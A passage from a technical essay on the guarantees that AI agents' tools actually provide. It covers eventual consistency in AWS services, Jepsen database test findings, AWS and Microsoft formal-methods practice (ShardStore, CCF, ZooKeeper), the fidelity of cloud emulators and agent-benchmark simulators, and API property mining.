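According to AWS's *Eventual consistency in the Amazon EC2 API*, a command to EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, may not reflect the result of the previous command. If a program starts a machine and immediately looks it up, EC2 may return `InvalidInstanceID.NotFound`, although the machine exists. The same error can follow a command to shut a machine down, even though the machine may still be running. An agent that takes "not found" literally could start a second machine in the first case and leave a machine running at the customer's expense in the second.

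AWS advises callers to repeat the query, starting with a wait of a couple of seconds and increasing it to as much as a few minutes. It also advises them to wait between commands even after a correct answer, because the next command may reach a part of the system that is less up to date. AWS states no maximum delay, so a prover has no $L$ to put in the contract and can't treat "not found" as proof of anything.

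A service can also strengthen its guarantees. Until December 2020, some operations in S3, Amazon's storage service, were only eventually consistent, so a listing, for example, could leave out a file that a program had just stored. AWS announced in *Amazon S3 now delivers strong read-after-write consistency automatically for all applications* (2020) that any read or listing after a successful write would show that write, in every region and with no change to customers' programs.

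This changed S3's behaviour without breaking any correct contract. A contract that allowed for stale reads also allows reads that are never stale, so old proofs still hold. The only drawback is that some scaffolds wait when they no longer need to. But a proof that relies on S3's new behaviour would fail if a developer moved the agent's files to an eventually consistent store.

### Databases that break their promises

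Careful reading of the documentation would have prevented the Azure outage and would prevent mistakes with EC2, but it doesn't help when a database doesn't behave as documented. The Jepsen project looks for such cases, and has tested more than two dozen databases and similar systems since 2013. It runs the real software on real clusters, sends random operations, often while crashing machines or cutting network links, and checks the recorded answers against a model of correct behaviour. These tests can find errors but can't prove that there are none.

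MariaDB Galera Cluster copies a database across several machines. According to MariaDB's documentation, changes are "instantly replicated to all other nodes", with no lag and no lost transactions. In *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2*, Kingsbury (2026) tested three-machine clusters with transactions that read lists or appended numbers to them. The transactions never appended the same number to a list twice, so each read showed which writes had taken effect and in what order.

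Stale reads occurred every few minutes, even when Kingsbury caused no faults. In one case, the cluster confirmed adding the number 9 to a list, but a transaction that began afterwards read the list without the 9.

Galera also lost confirmed writes. MariaDB recommends a setting that lets a machine confirm a write before saving it to disk, reasoning that the other machines can restore it. When all three machines crashed at about the same time, there was nothing to restore it from, and a one-minute test lost nine confirmed values. A safer setting made losses much rarer, but a combination of crashes and network failures still erased some confirmed writes about once every few hours of testing. All four problems Kingsbury reported were unresolved when the analysis came out in March 2026.

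For the invoice scaffold, a lost charge is worse than a stale list, which will eventually show the charge. A lost charge never appears, even though the bank may have taken the money, so an empty list doesn't prove that no charge was made, however long the scaffold waits.

ParticleDB is a newer database aimed at AI agents. Its maker, Orkes, advertised "Full ACID", meaning that transactions take effect completely, don't interfere with each other and survive crashes. In October, in work that Orkes paid for, Kingsbury reported 96 problems (*ParticleDB 1.1.4*, 2026). Most could occur with only one server, one client and no faults, so replication did not cause them. All but ten appeared to be fixed by the last version tested, but its default mode still lost confirmed writes in normal operation. Orkes says a later version fixes the rest.

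The ParticleDB home page had also described the database as "formally proven" with TLA+. Kingsbury found no specification available during the tests, and it is unclear what Orkes had proved or whether the proof applied to the database as built. A prover should ask to see the specification before relying on a claim like this.

Experts sometimes know about a broken guarantee long before most customers do. In *Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL 17.4*, Kingsbury (2025) found that in healthy clusters of Amazon's hosted PostgreSQL database, one reader sometimes sees only the first of two writes while another sees only the second, so they disagree about the order. Amazon confirmed the behaviour in *Understanding transaction visibility in PostgreSQL clusters with read replicas*, adding that ordinary PostgreSQL behaves the same way and that PostgreSQL's developers had discussed the issue openly since at least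 2013.

### When an accurate read goes out of date

Even a strongly consistent read shows only the state at the time of the read. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that an agent keeps the values it has read in its context (the text the model works from) and goes on treating them as current after someone else has changed them. The invoice proof avoids this problem by assuming that no other program charges the same invoices.

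Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured what happens without such an assumption. They used 16 kinds of operation, such as deleting a file or granting somebody access, on a PostgreSQL database. In one example, an agent is about to promote a snapshot of data that has passed validation. Before it acts, another program may record that the validation has failed, which makes the promotion unsafe, or it may only update an audit field, which doesn't matter.

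They first tested the obvious method, which is to read the record, check it, then write. When the other program made its change between the check and the write, 45.5% of decisions ended in an unsafe write, the same as with no check at all. The check therefore gives no protection against a change that comes after it. The exact percentage probably just reflects how many of the scripted conditions were harmful, since it equals 5 out of 11.

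In the other methods, the database checks a condition and makes the change in a single step. None of them allowed an unsafe write in 3,520 scripted decisions per method, but they differed in how many harmless changes they blocked.

| Condition inside the write | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Actions completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
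| The record's version number hasn't changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| The facts that make the action safe still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

The version check works only if the scaffold, rather than the model, supplies the version number. When Zheng and colleagues used the number in the model's request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. The models were small, and one of them, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its requests. If the snapshot was at version 17 and the model wrote 18, a failed validation could move the record to version 18 before the check, which would then pass even though the model had seen version 17.

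Checking the facts themselves has a different weakness because it covers only the facts someone has listed. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards outside their listed conditions, the check missed all five. A condition on one record also can't detect a change to another record or an outside service unless the programs making those changes coordinate with the write.

For invoices, the equivalent would be a single call that charges invoice 7 only if it has no charge yet. The payment service would have to offer that call, and its database would have to stop other transactions from changing the invoice between the check and the charge. In Kingsbury's tests of Galera, other transactions sometimes changed a list between one transaction's read and its write, even when every machine was healthy.

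## How cloud providers check a service against a formal specification

Kingsbury found the faults in Galera and ParticleDB by sending operations and checking the responses. A cloud provider also has the source code, so it could in principle prove that its service meets its specification. But *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) reports that full proofs of storage systems have needed 3 to 10 times as much proof and specification as code. Someone also has to update the proof whenever the code changes, which can be every day for a large cloud service.

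Some providers use what they call lightweight formal methods instead of complete proof. Their engineers write a reference model, a small executable program that defines what the service should do. Before each release, they run the model and the real code on the same operations and compare the results, which is known as conformance checking. A mismatch means that either the code or the model is wrong, but the check covers only the operations that were tested.

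### A small store with one fault

A key-value store is a program that keeps one value under each key. Suppose a store saves time by holding new values in a memory buffer and moving them to disk later, which is called a flush. Its reference model needs only a dictionary `d`, with no buffer or disk.

| Operation | Reference model | Real store |
|---|---|---|
| `put(k, v)` | Set `d[k]` to `v` | Set `buffer[k]` to `v` |
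| `get(k)` | Return `d[k]`, or nothing | Return `buffer[k]`, or else `disk[k]`, or else nothing |
| `delete(k)` | Remove `k` from `d` | Remove `k` from `buffer` |
| `flush()` | Do nothing | Move the contents of `buffer` to `disk` |

The fault is in the real store's `delete`, which leaves any copy on the disk. The obvious unit test puts a key, deletes it and looks it up. That test passes, because the key is still in the buffer. A conformance checker instead runs a random sequence of operations on both programs, such as this one:

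```
put(3, a)   put(7, b)   get(3)   flush()   put(5, c)
delete(7)   get(5)      flush()  get(7)
```

On the last operation, the model returns nothing and the store returns `b`. The checker then shrinks the sequence. It removes one operation at a time and reruns the rest, restoring the operation if the mismatch disappears. Five of the nine operations turn out to be unnecessary, which leaves

```
put(7, b)   flush()   delete(7)   get(7)
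```

and a programmer can see from these four what is wrong.

Whether a random test finds this fault depends heavily on how it picks keys. If each operation is equally likely and there are only 10 keys, the chance that four operations in a row have this form is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^4 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{25{,}600},$$

so a computer will find it almost at once. If the keys are arbitrary 32-bit numbers, the chance falls to about 1 in $5 \times 10^{21}$, because `delete` and `get` almost never pick a key that is in the store. The list of operations matters too. If it left out `flush`, and the store flushed only after a million writes, no short test would ever fail.

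### ShardStore

ShardStore is the program that stores customers' data on disk in Amazon's S3. When Bornholt and colleagues described it in 2021, it had over 40,000 lines of Rust code and already held hundreds of petabytes. It is a key-value store, and its index is a more elaborate version of the buffer and disk above. The reference model for the index is a hash map, a standard kind of dictionary. Together, the reference models for ShardStore have 450 lines, about 1% of the size of the implementation.

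The team wrote the first models in specialised modelling languages, but switched to Rust after discussing who would maintain them. ShardStore's engineers can read Rust models and can also use them as test doubles, which are simple stand-ins for a component when testing other code. For example, unit tests for the API layer run on the model, a hash map, instead of the real index. An engineer who adds a feature often has to update the model to get the unit tests working, so the specification stays current without anybody having to remember to update it.

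The random sequences include reads, writes and background jobs such as clean restarts and reclamation, which frees disk space by moving the data still in use and wiping the rest. These jobs do nothing in the model, so any visible effect they have on the real store is a fault. After each operation, the test compares the model's result with the real store's and checks that both hold the same keys and values. The test runs the store's real code and simulates only the disk.

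The team biases its tests towards reading keys that an earlier operation wrote, and towards data sizes close to that of a disk page, where mistakes are common. Copying the mix of sizes and operations in customers' traffic made no difference. The team is wary of elaborate choices like this because the tests are supposed to expose the engineers' assumptions rather than repeat them.

Shrinking reduced one failing sequence from 61 operations, including 9 crashes and 226 KiB of written data, to 6 operations, with one crash and two bytes of data. Shrinking requires a rerun to behave exactly like the original, so the team had to remove sources of randomness that programmers rarely think about, such as the order in which Rust's hash map lists its entries.

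The comparison is looser when the test simulates disk errors. An operation that writes to disk three times may fail on one write after completing the others, and a model that tracked every possible outcome would soon become unmanageable. After an injected error, the test therefore allows a read to return no data, but never the wrong data. The invoice scaffold's contract similarly allows an error to mean "unknown".

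### A crash that lost saved data

A crash may legitimately destroy a write that hasn't reached the disk, so the test can't require the store to match the model exactly afterwards. Every write returns an object that the caller can use to check whether the data is safe yet. After a simulated crash, the test checks that all data reported as safe is still readable, unless a later write replaced it. After a clean shutdown, the store must report every write as safe, because otherwise it could pass by never reporting anything as safe.

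This check caught a fault in a planned change to reclamation. ShardStore writes data in chunks. Each chunk begins with a two-byte marker and a random ID, and ends with the same ID, so that a program reading the disk can confirm where the chunk ends. Suppose chunk A fills one page of the disk, and the last two bytes of its closing ID spill onto the next page.

1. The machine crashes after saving the first page but before saving the second. A is damaged, but ShardStore never reported it as safe, so nothing is wrong yet.
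2. After the restart, ShardStore writes chunk B at the start of the second page and reports it as safe. B's two-byte marker is now where the last two bytes of A should be.
3. Reclamation scans this part of the disk. Normally it would see that A's opening and closing IDs differ, skip A and find B. But if the two lost bytes happened to equal the marker, A looks complete.
4. The scan continues from the apparent end of A, which is inside B, so it never recognises B as a chunk.
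5. Reclamation wipes the area, and B is gone.

The fault occurs only if two random bytes match a given marker (a 1 in 65,536 chance), a chunk has the right length, and a crash loses exactly one page. Few people would think to write a test for that combination. The random tests found the fault and reduced it to a smaller failing case before the engineer submitted the change for review. S3 keeps copies on several machines, so a fault like this on one machine would require a lot of repair work but wouldn't lose customer data.

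### Overlapping operations

The tests above run one operation at a time, while a real disk serves several requests at once alongside background jobs. Overlapping operations are correct if their results are the same as if each had happened at a single instant, in some order. This property is called linearizability. A fault may appear only when the processor switches between two jobs at a particular moment, so the team uses tools that control the switching. Loom tries every order in which the steps of a small piece of code can run. Shuttle, which the team wrote, picks orders at random for tests too large for Loom. Some of these tests have more than a million steps.

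Loom found a fault in which one job wrote new index entries to disk, but reclamation ran before the job had recorded their location. Reclamation erased the entries because nothing referred to them yet. The team has no automatic method for checking crashes and overlapping operations together, so a fault that occurs only when both happen could go undetected.

### Sixteen issues, two of them in the models

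The checks stopped 16 issues from reaching production: 5 in ordinary operation, 5 involving crashes and 6 involving concurrency. Two of the issues are described as mistakes in the reference models. One model went wrong after a crash during reclamation, and another reused identifiers that other code assumed to be unique. It is somewhat reassuring that the checks caught these, because such mistakes can remain for years in a specification that nobody runs, as they did in some specifications of the verified systems.

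The models and their test programs have 8,872 lines, 20% as many as the implementation. (AWS's *How automated reasoning helps Amazon S3 innovate at scale* gives 13%, which is roughly their share of the whole code base when ordinary tests are included.) Two formal methods specialists worked on them full time for nine months, and a third did so for three months. By the time of the paper, ShardStore's own engineers, none of whom had used formal methods before, had last edited 18% of the lines in the test programs. According to later slides for *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, non-specialists account for 20% of the model code, and a third of the engineers have written models or checks.

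Bornholt and colleagues know of one fault that the tests should have caught but didn't. An engineer had added a cache, a fast store for recently used data, and every test made it so large that no data was ever missing from it. The tests therefore never ran the code that handles missing data, which contained the fault. A human reviewer noticed it, and the tests also found it once the team made the cache smaller. The team now measures which lines of code the tests run.

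ShardStore has to pass tens of millions of random test sequences before each deployment, but rare faults can still go undetected. If $N$ independent tests all pass, the chance that the next one fails is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence, which is 1 in 10 million for 30 million sequences. S3 as a whole handles over 200 million requests a second, so a fault that affected one request in 10 million would occur about 20 times a second. The comparison is rough because real requests aren't distributed like the test sequences, but it shows why the choice of tests matters more than their number.

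### Checking what a running system did

The other main method, trace validation, checks whether the specification allows the behavior recorded in a system's logs. These logs can come from existing tests or, if the provider records enough, from production.

The difficulty is that logs are incomplete. Suppose a payment service's log shows that `charge(7)` succeeded at 0:01 and that `list_charges(7)` returned an empty list at 0:02. The specification includes a step that the log doesn't record, in which a lagging replica receives the charge. The checker looks for any placement of the unrecorded steps that makes the whole log legal. If the specification permits a lag of five seconds, the replica may not have caught up yet, and the log passes. If the specification promises strong consistency, no placement works and the log fails. In general, let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of all complete behaviours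 that fit the log and $\mathcal{S}$ the set that the specification allows. The log passes if

$$\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{S} \neq \emptyset.$$

A sparse log fits many behaviours and so passes easily, which makes the check only as strong as the logging.

*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) applies trace validation to CCF, Microsoft's open-source software for running tamper-proof ledgers. CCF's servers agree on the order of transactions using a modified version of Raft, the protocol proved correct with Verdi. Microsoft had changed Raft so much that nobody had a proof for the modified version. The team's TLA+ specification of the protocol has 1,134 lines, and the C++ implementation has 2,174. The team added 15 logging statements, which Microsoft leaves out of production builds, and 369 lines that connect the log to the specification.

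Getting most of the logs to pass took about two engineer-months. Much of that time went into deciding whether each mismatch came from the code, the specification or both. The team also changed the model checker to stop at the first legal behaviour it finds, which reduced one check from about an hour to less than a second.

The whole project found six serious bugs in the protocol, and Microsoft fixed all of them before they affected a customer. Five could have broken the servers' agreement on which transactions were permanent. Trace validation found some directly and led the team to others. In one case, the leading server keeps a number for how much of the transaction log each other server is known to hold, and it treats a transaction as permanent once a majority hold it. In the specification, a rejection from another server did not change this number, but the logs showed the real code lowering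 it. The team changed one line of the specification to match the code. Exploring the new specification then produced a 34-state run in which the leader declared transactions permanent too early, and a 150-line test confirmed that the real code could do the same.

CCF's existing tests had already been triggering another of the bugs, but no one noticed because no programmer had written a check for it in the right place. Trace validation compares every logged state with the specification, so no one has to guess where to check.

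*Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, by Brooker and Desai, describes PObserve, a tool AWS built in 2023 to check logs from tests and production against formal specifications. The specifications are written in P, a language in which engineers describe a system as communicating state machines. The S3 team used P to check the design of its move from eventual to strong consistency. With PObserve, AWS can check the same properties again in the finished system.

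### ZooKeeper at several levels of detail

A specification that treats several of the code's steps as one can look right and still hide faults. Ouyang, Huang and colleagues found this problem in ZooKeeper (*Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification*, 2025). ZooKeeper is an open-source coordination service, and Anvil's proof assumes that its API behaves correctly.

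When ZooKeeper's servers choose a new leader, each of the others records the new leader's term number, saves the transactions it has received and sends an acknowledgement. The earlier TLA+ specification of the system treats this as one indivisible step. The Java code performs these as separate actions, some on different threads. A server that crashes partway through may have the new term number but not the transactions, a state that never occurs in the specification.

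Splitting every step of the specification in this way would create too many states to check. Even with the larger steps, the model checker could not finish checking a standard configuration of three servers in ten days. Ouyang and colleagues therefore wrote several versions of each part and combined them, using small steps for the part under study and large steps for the rest. For example, they replaced eight steps for electing a leader and preparing the servers with a single step that picks the leader and moves every server to the next phase. The replacement must preserve every change to the variables that the part under study depends on. They prove that this part then behaves the same as it would in the full version.

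This table gives the time the checker took to find a first violation in ZooKeeper 3.7.0:

| Leader election | Copying of transactions | Time to first violation |
|---|---|---|
| Original steps | Original steps | None found in 24 hours |
| One large step | Original steps | None (search finished in 12 minutes) |
| Original steps | Small steps | 8 hours 32 minutes |
| One large step | Small steps | 11 seconds |

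The most worrying row is the one where the checker found no errors after 12 minutes, because it had explored every state of that specification and the real code was still faulty.

In ZooKeeper 3.9.1, the model checker found six severe bugs that caused lost data, inconsistent data or servers that failed to synchronise. It found each in less than two minutes, but five of the six could be found only when the specification modelled the system in smaller steps. The checker also tested four fixes that developers had proposed, and found a violation of the specification in each within five minutes. In the verified solution, a server saves the transactions before it records the new term number. ZooKeeper has since merged the verified fixes.

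To keep the ZooKeeper specifications in line with the code, runs are generated from a specification and the real servers are forced to follow them. The CCF team works in the opposite direction, checking runs of the code against the specification. The ZooKeeper method can miss anything the code does that the specification leaves out. One person who knew both ZooKeeper and TLA+ well wrote the three main combinations of specifications in 18, 8 and 40 hours.

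### A model of S3's public API

ShardStore's models describe components that no customer calls directly. *High Fidelity Models for Large Scale Stateful Services (Operational Systems)*, published in July 2026 by AWS engineers Jaber, Jin and colleagues, describes an executable Java model of S3's public API, which is much closer to a tool's contract. AWS compares S3 with this model after the ordinary tests and before each deployment, and these comparisons have stopped more than 300 potential regressions.

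The S3 API is harder to describe than it looks. GetObject, the operation that reads a file, has 21 input parameters. Suppose a caller asks for the first 5,242,881 bytes of a file and for a checksum, a short code for detecting corruption. If the file is no longer than that, S3 returns the whole file with its checksum. If the file is longer, S3 returns the requested bytes, and includes a checksum only if someone uploaded the file in parts and the first part has exactly that length. The checksum is then the one for that part. An agent's contract for "read a file" is unlikely to include any of these details.

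GetObject has at least $10^{25}$ combinations of inputs and stored data that differ in some relevant way. To make testing feasible, Jaber and colleagues group values that should behave alike and test the groups. In their simplified example, a request names a bucket (a container for files) and a key (the file's name), and may ask for a checksum. If the bucket exists, the key may exist, be missing or be invalid. If the bucket is missing or its name is invalid, the key can only be missing or invalid. That makes $3 + 2 + 2 = 7$ combinations of bucket and key. The checksum option may be absent, valid or invalid, so there are $7 \times 3 = 21$ cases. For each case, the tool creates the necessary buckets and files, picks one concrete request and compares the two responses. The tests can miss a fault that affects only some values in a group.

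When a request contains two mistakes, more than one error message may be correct, and the model accepts any of them. But the tool also records which one a given implementation returns and raises an alarm if it later returns another. Customers' programs may depend on the original message even though the specification doesn't guarantee it, a problem known as Hyrum's law.

In a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, George Lewis of Amazon S3 said the S3 team builds its model of the service from public documentation, internal specifications and logs of real requests. If customers already do something, Lewis said, it is part of the specification even if nobody has written it down. The team also compares S3 with the model in a few production regions and plans to do so in all of them, because a system that S3 depends on may change its error codes after S3 has passed every test.

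AWS still produces complete proofs for a few components. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how engineers spent four years rebuilding the program that decides whether to allow a request to AWS. The program runs a billion times a second. They wrote the new version in Dafny to behave exactly like the old one, and AWS deployed it in 2024. P has also gained a verification backend that proves properties of a design for all scenarios, whereas its older checker searches for counterexamples. At Oracle, a cloud verification team uses TLA+ to check system designs.

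### What this gives a tool's user

A contract $C$ must allow everything its tool $T$ does, and a provider's model $M$ splits that test into two steps. With $B(X)$ for the set of behaviours that $X$ allows, they are

$$B(T) \subseteq B(M) \subseteq B(C).$$

The provider's checks give good evidence, but not proof, that the model covers everything the service does. A prover could establish, perhaps automatically, that the contract allows everything in the model, but would need a copy of the model to do so. Most of these models are internal, so the prover usually has to guess from the documentation whether the contract allows everything in the model.

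The checked model may also cover too little of the service. AWS says ShardStore is one of more than 300 programs that make up S3. Two of those programs could interact incorrectly even if each one matches its own model. An agent may also reach S3 through a small MCP server that none of these checks cover.

The model of the public API records what S3 does, including oddities, so even this model would not make S3 behave as a reader of its documentation expects. If S3 returns a success code for a copy that failed, a faithful model does the same, and the comparison will stop an engineer from changing that behaviour by accident. The checks therefore support the *stability* assumption more than any other. They cover one request at a time, and Jaber and colleagues treat temporary server errors as an exception to the behaviour the model predicts. The model probably can't show whether a request that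 ended in a 500 error took effect, which is what an agent most needs to know before it retries.

A few providers do publish specifications that a computer can read:

| Specification | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos DB, in TLA+ | Which values a read may return at each consistency level | Transactions |
| CCF, in TLA+ | The order and status of transactions, and which earlier ones each can see | What an application built on CCF does |
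| Cedar, in Dafny | Whether a policy permits a request | What the request does once permitted |

Cedar is AWS's language for writing access rules. Brooker and Desai report that AWS proved security properties of a Dafny version of Cedar, tested the production version against it, and published the Dafny code and test procedures so that users can check the work. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language* reports that AWS also offers a product that applies access rules to agents, and that it proves the correctness of the product's policy language in Lean. These proofs help establish which calls an agent may make, but they don't cover what a tool does when called. No payment, email or booking service appears to publish anything comparable.

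CCF's specification for clients has 375 lines and only two variables, the history of messages between clients and the service and the transaction logs of successive leaders. Howard and colleagues used the model checker to test whether a read-only transaction always shows every write committed earlier, a property called *visibility*. In four seconds, it found a 12-step run in which an old leader that has not yet detected its replacement responds without the latest write. The documentation had been ambiguous about whether this could happen. Microsoft kept the behaviour, which is rare and harmless for most applications, but the specification now makes it clear to a prover that visibility fails in this case.

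The team then checked the real service against this specification in about one engineer-week. They called only its web API and did not change its source code. A customer with a copy of the specification could do the same.

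## Testing a tool's contract from outside

Howard and colleagues could test Microsoft's ledger service through its web API because they had a formal specification to compare it with. Few tools have one, so someone who can't see a tool's code can send calls and look at the results, but needs another standard for what the results should be. Many developers use an emulator, a program that imitates a cloud service on their own machine.

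### The same calls to a service and its emulator

Differential testing is like conformance checking, but it compares two systems without treating either as the specification. *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators* (Mazhar, Alam and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare five storage services with their emulators. Microsoft's Azurite emulates Azure's Blob, Queue and Table services. LocalStack, from an independent company, emulates Amazon's S3 and DynamoDB, among other services.

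A fuzzer generated sequences of calls, varying the arguments within the limits given in each API's description and learning which calls depend on earlier ones. After each call, the team compared the status codes, error messages and stored data. They ran the fuzzer on each emulator for more than ten hours, until no new differences appeared.

A fuzzer found differences between cloud emulators and the real services in 94 of 255 APIs (37%), counting each operation as a separate API. The share ranged from 1 of 15 for Azure's Table service to 27 of 53 for DynamoDB. The emulators' developers had certified 37 of the 94 as fully supported. The true number is probably higher, because a better fuzzer might find more. The comparison also left out timeouts and data consistency, so it doesn't cover late commits or stale reads.

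The team sorted the 98 differences in these APIs by the harm they do to a developer.

| Harm | Example | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| Code works on the emulator but fails on the service | Azurite accepts an upload with a malformed source address, which Azure rejects | 35 |
| Code fails on the emulator but works on the service | LocalStack rejects a request to back up a DynamoDB table because it lacks that feature | 45 |
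| Both reject the call, but the emulator's error is misleading | Given an invalid file name to copy, S3 returns a 400 error that explains the problem, while LocalStack returns a 500 | 18 |

Seven of the differences did not show in the responses. For example, when a caller restores a deleted container (a folder for files), Azure brings back the old container with its contents, while Azurite returns the same response but creates an empty container. The team noticed only because they had written separate checks of the stored data for each service.

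### Why emulators differ

Defects in the implementation caused 45 of the 98 differences. Most were features the emulator, Azurite, lacked, and others were bugs. Two of the bugs were in Azure. In one, when a caller asked to lock a file for an extremely long time, Azure crashed with a 500 error, while Azurite correctly returned a 400.

Another 32 differences came from incomplete specifications. Azure Blob's machine-readable description gives constraints for only 63 of 107 parameters (59%). Those constraints cover data types, ranges and default values, but not behaviour, such as whether a deletion has finished when the call returns. Microsoft generates part of Azurite's code from this description, so Azurite tends to skip any check the description lacks. Both emulators also accepted some unauthorized requests that the real services refuse. The authorization requirement usually appeared in the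 prose documentation, which a code generator can't use.

The other 21 differences concerned behaviour that the specifications don't cover. For example, when an S3 bucket has no policy, S3 returns "not found" to a request for the policy's status, while LocalStack returns a success code and an empty policy. A developer who tested a scaffold only on LocalStack might never have seen the error.

To see whether these differences affect real software, Mazhar and colleagues ran the test suites of ten open-source projects on both the emulators and the services. In five projects, a total of 100 tests gave different results: all 9 of the relevant tests in Alpakka, 79 of 101 in DurableTask, and 12 in the other three projects. Of these, 96 passed on the emulator and failed on the real service. One DurableTask test deletes a container and creates a new one with the same name. Azurite, the emulator, deletes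 the container before it responds, so the test always passes. Azure responds first and deletes later, so it may refuse to create the new container while it is still deleting the old one.

The team suggests running tests on the emulator first, then repeating a test on the real service if it uses an API known to behave differently there. The repeat can be skipped if the same sequence of calls has already given matching results on both. Depending on the project, this avoided anywhere from none to all of the calls to the real service. As a longer-term fix, the team proposes that providers offer checked reference models like ShardStore's as emulators.

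### Agents tested on simulated tools

In the notation used for reference models, testing a contract $C$ on an emulator $M$ gives evidence that $B(M) \subseteq B(C)$, meaning that the contract allows everything the emulator does. A proof about the running agent needs $B(T) \subseteq B(C)$ for the real tool $T$. The first implies the second only if $B(T) \subseteq B(M)$, meaning that the emulator can do everything the real tool does. The Azure and Amazon results show how often this condition fails, even for emulators that thousands of developers use.

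Agent benchmarks have the same gap. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) simulates 35 services, including Gmail, Slack and Stripe, with 809 tools. A vendor's engineers built the simulations from documentation with the help of coding agents, and the simulations pass all of their 33,000 unit tests. Those tests are good evidence that the simulated Stripe does what its builders intended, but the builders may have misread the documentation, or the documentation may be wrong. The simulations are also deterministic, so the same agent behaviour always has the same outcome. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but a scaffold that never duplicates a charge in the simulation may still do so on the real service, where request timing varies.

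Simulators can match a service more closely if their builders call the real one. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, did this for applications such as Slack and Instagram because documentation often omits implicit constraints and error handling. People first wrote valid calls to the live servers. A language model then altered the calls to make them fail, for example by leaving out a required field or combining contradictory arguments. A language model used the recorded responses to write a Python program that imitates each tool and preserves changes between calls. *MCP-Persona* describes the copies as reproducing the exact conditions under which the live servers refuse a call, but that can be true only of conditions that the test calls reached.

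Other simulators have a language model make up each response. *ParaAgent* (2026) trains agents on such a simulator, built from 241,949 real request-response pairs. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) warns that these simulators hallucinate and track state inconsistently. A simulated payment service might list a charge on one call and omit it on the next, and a developer would learn nothing from this about the lag in a real service.

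One experiment supports using a simulator to see how a model reacts to injected faults. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), researchers replaced a simulated distance calculator with a live driving-distance service from the mapping company Amap and retrained their models. When they disturbed the tool's answers, for instance by returning errors or empty results, the models failed in the same patterns as they had with the simulated tool. However, the experiment replaced only one tool, which was read-only.

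### Emulators written from documentation

Hand-written emulators also cover too few services and operations. LocalStack imitates 95 of Amazon's more than 240 services, and Moto, the software it is built on, handles only 5 of the 45 operations of Amazon's network firewall. *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* (Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to write the emulator from the provider's documentation.

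The model describes each resource, such as a virtual machine, as a state machine instead of writing ordinary code. The state machine lists variables and the operations that change them. An operation may only read a variable, write one, check a condition, or call an operation of another resource. In the simplest example, a public internet address can be attached to a network card. The operation that attaches it first checks that both are in the same region (a precondition), then records the attachment on each (a postcondition). An operation can change only the variables written by it or by the operations it calls, so the description also contains a frame condition, meaning that all other variables stay the same. The emulator is built so that this condition always holds, but the real service may change more.

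The team tested a prototype on 12 short sequences of calls to Amazon's cloud, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The emulator made of state machines matched the real responses in 11 of them. A second emulator, which the same model wrote as ordinary code directly from the documentation, matched in only 3. In one mismatch, the second emulator returned a success code when asked to start a machine that was already running, where Amazon returns an error. Twelve sequences are far too few to estimate how often either emulator would be wrong in general use.

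The documentation may be wrong too, so the full design also compares the emulator with the real cloud. A program works out which conditions each operation checks, generates a test for each combination of conditions, runs it on both systems, and has the language model repair the emulator where the results differ. Bhatnagar and colleagues aim to get the most common paths right and don't guarantee completeness. A condition that the documentation omits will be hard to find this way, because the emulator has no check from which to generate a test.

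Until somebody makes that comparison, an emulator like this adds little evidence that a contract is correct. If a prover writes the contract from the same documentation used to build the emulator, checking the contract against the emulator only compares two interpretations of that documentation.

### Properties mined from responses

A tester can also look for regularities in the tool's own responses, without an emulator. *AGORA* (Alonso, Segura and Ruiz-Cortés, 2023) introduced a program that does this for web APIs. Its successor, AGORA+, converts recorded requests and responses into input for Daikon, a program that detects invariants, or properties that always hold (*MASTOR*, 2026). For example, in responses from Yelp, a business directory, the country code always has two letters, and the stated total is never smaller than the number of businesses listed.

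AGORA+'s developers say fifty recorded calls are usually enough, but some patterns in a sample that size are coincidences. If all the customers in the sample happen to be active, AGORA+ may conclude that the field `active` is always true. Alonso, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2025) measured this in *SATORI* on 17 operations from 12 commercial and public APIs, after labelling over 10,000 possible properties by hand. They found that 77% of the single-field properties AGORA+ reported were correct, but only 35% of properties of the form "this field is always true" were.

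SATORI works from the API's description and makes no calls. It gives the language model GPT-4o the name and description of each field in a response and prompts it for the values the field should hold. The model's answers were right 81% of the time. SATORI and the method that observes responses each find properties that the other misses, since the description may list a field's permitted values but only observation shows how long a list can get. Together they found 90% of the labelled properties.

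Running both sets of checks on 10,000 recorded calls per operation exposed 22 real bugs in eight APIs. For example, fields in a US bank regulator's API hold "Y" or "N", though the documentation gives "1" or "0". In 15 cases, GitHub created a repository with a different licence from the one requested. AGORA+ caught this with the rule that the two licences must be equal, which is a postcondition in a form that Soteria's monitor could test. AGORA+ found 13 of the 22 bugs, but it found only 7 of those 13 in all ten repetitions of the experiment, because its results depended on which fifty calls it had learned from.

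Checking responses against a set of expected properties still misses many wrong values. A rule about the format or range of prices, for example, won't catch a price of 40 dollars that becomes 45. When Alonso and colleagues altered one value in otherwise correct responses, AGORA+'s valid properties detected 51% of the changes, SATORI's detected 31%, and the two together detected 55%. Even the complete hand-labelled set of single-field properties detected only 48%.

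Metamorphic testing can catch some of these errors. It compares the responses to two related calls, so it can be used when nobody knows the right response to either. For example, every charge listed for the first week of March should also be listed for the whole of March, at the same price. Khan, Mughees and colleagues (2026) apply this method with language models in *Multi-Agent LLM-based Metamorphic Testing for REST APIs*.

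### Learning what a call changes

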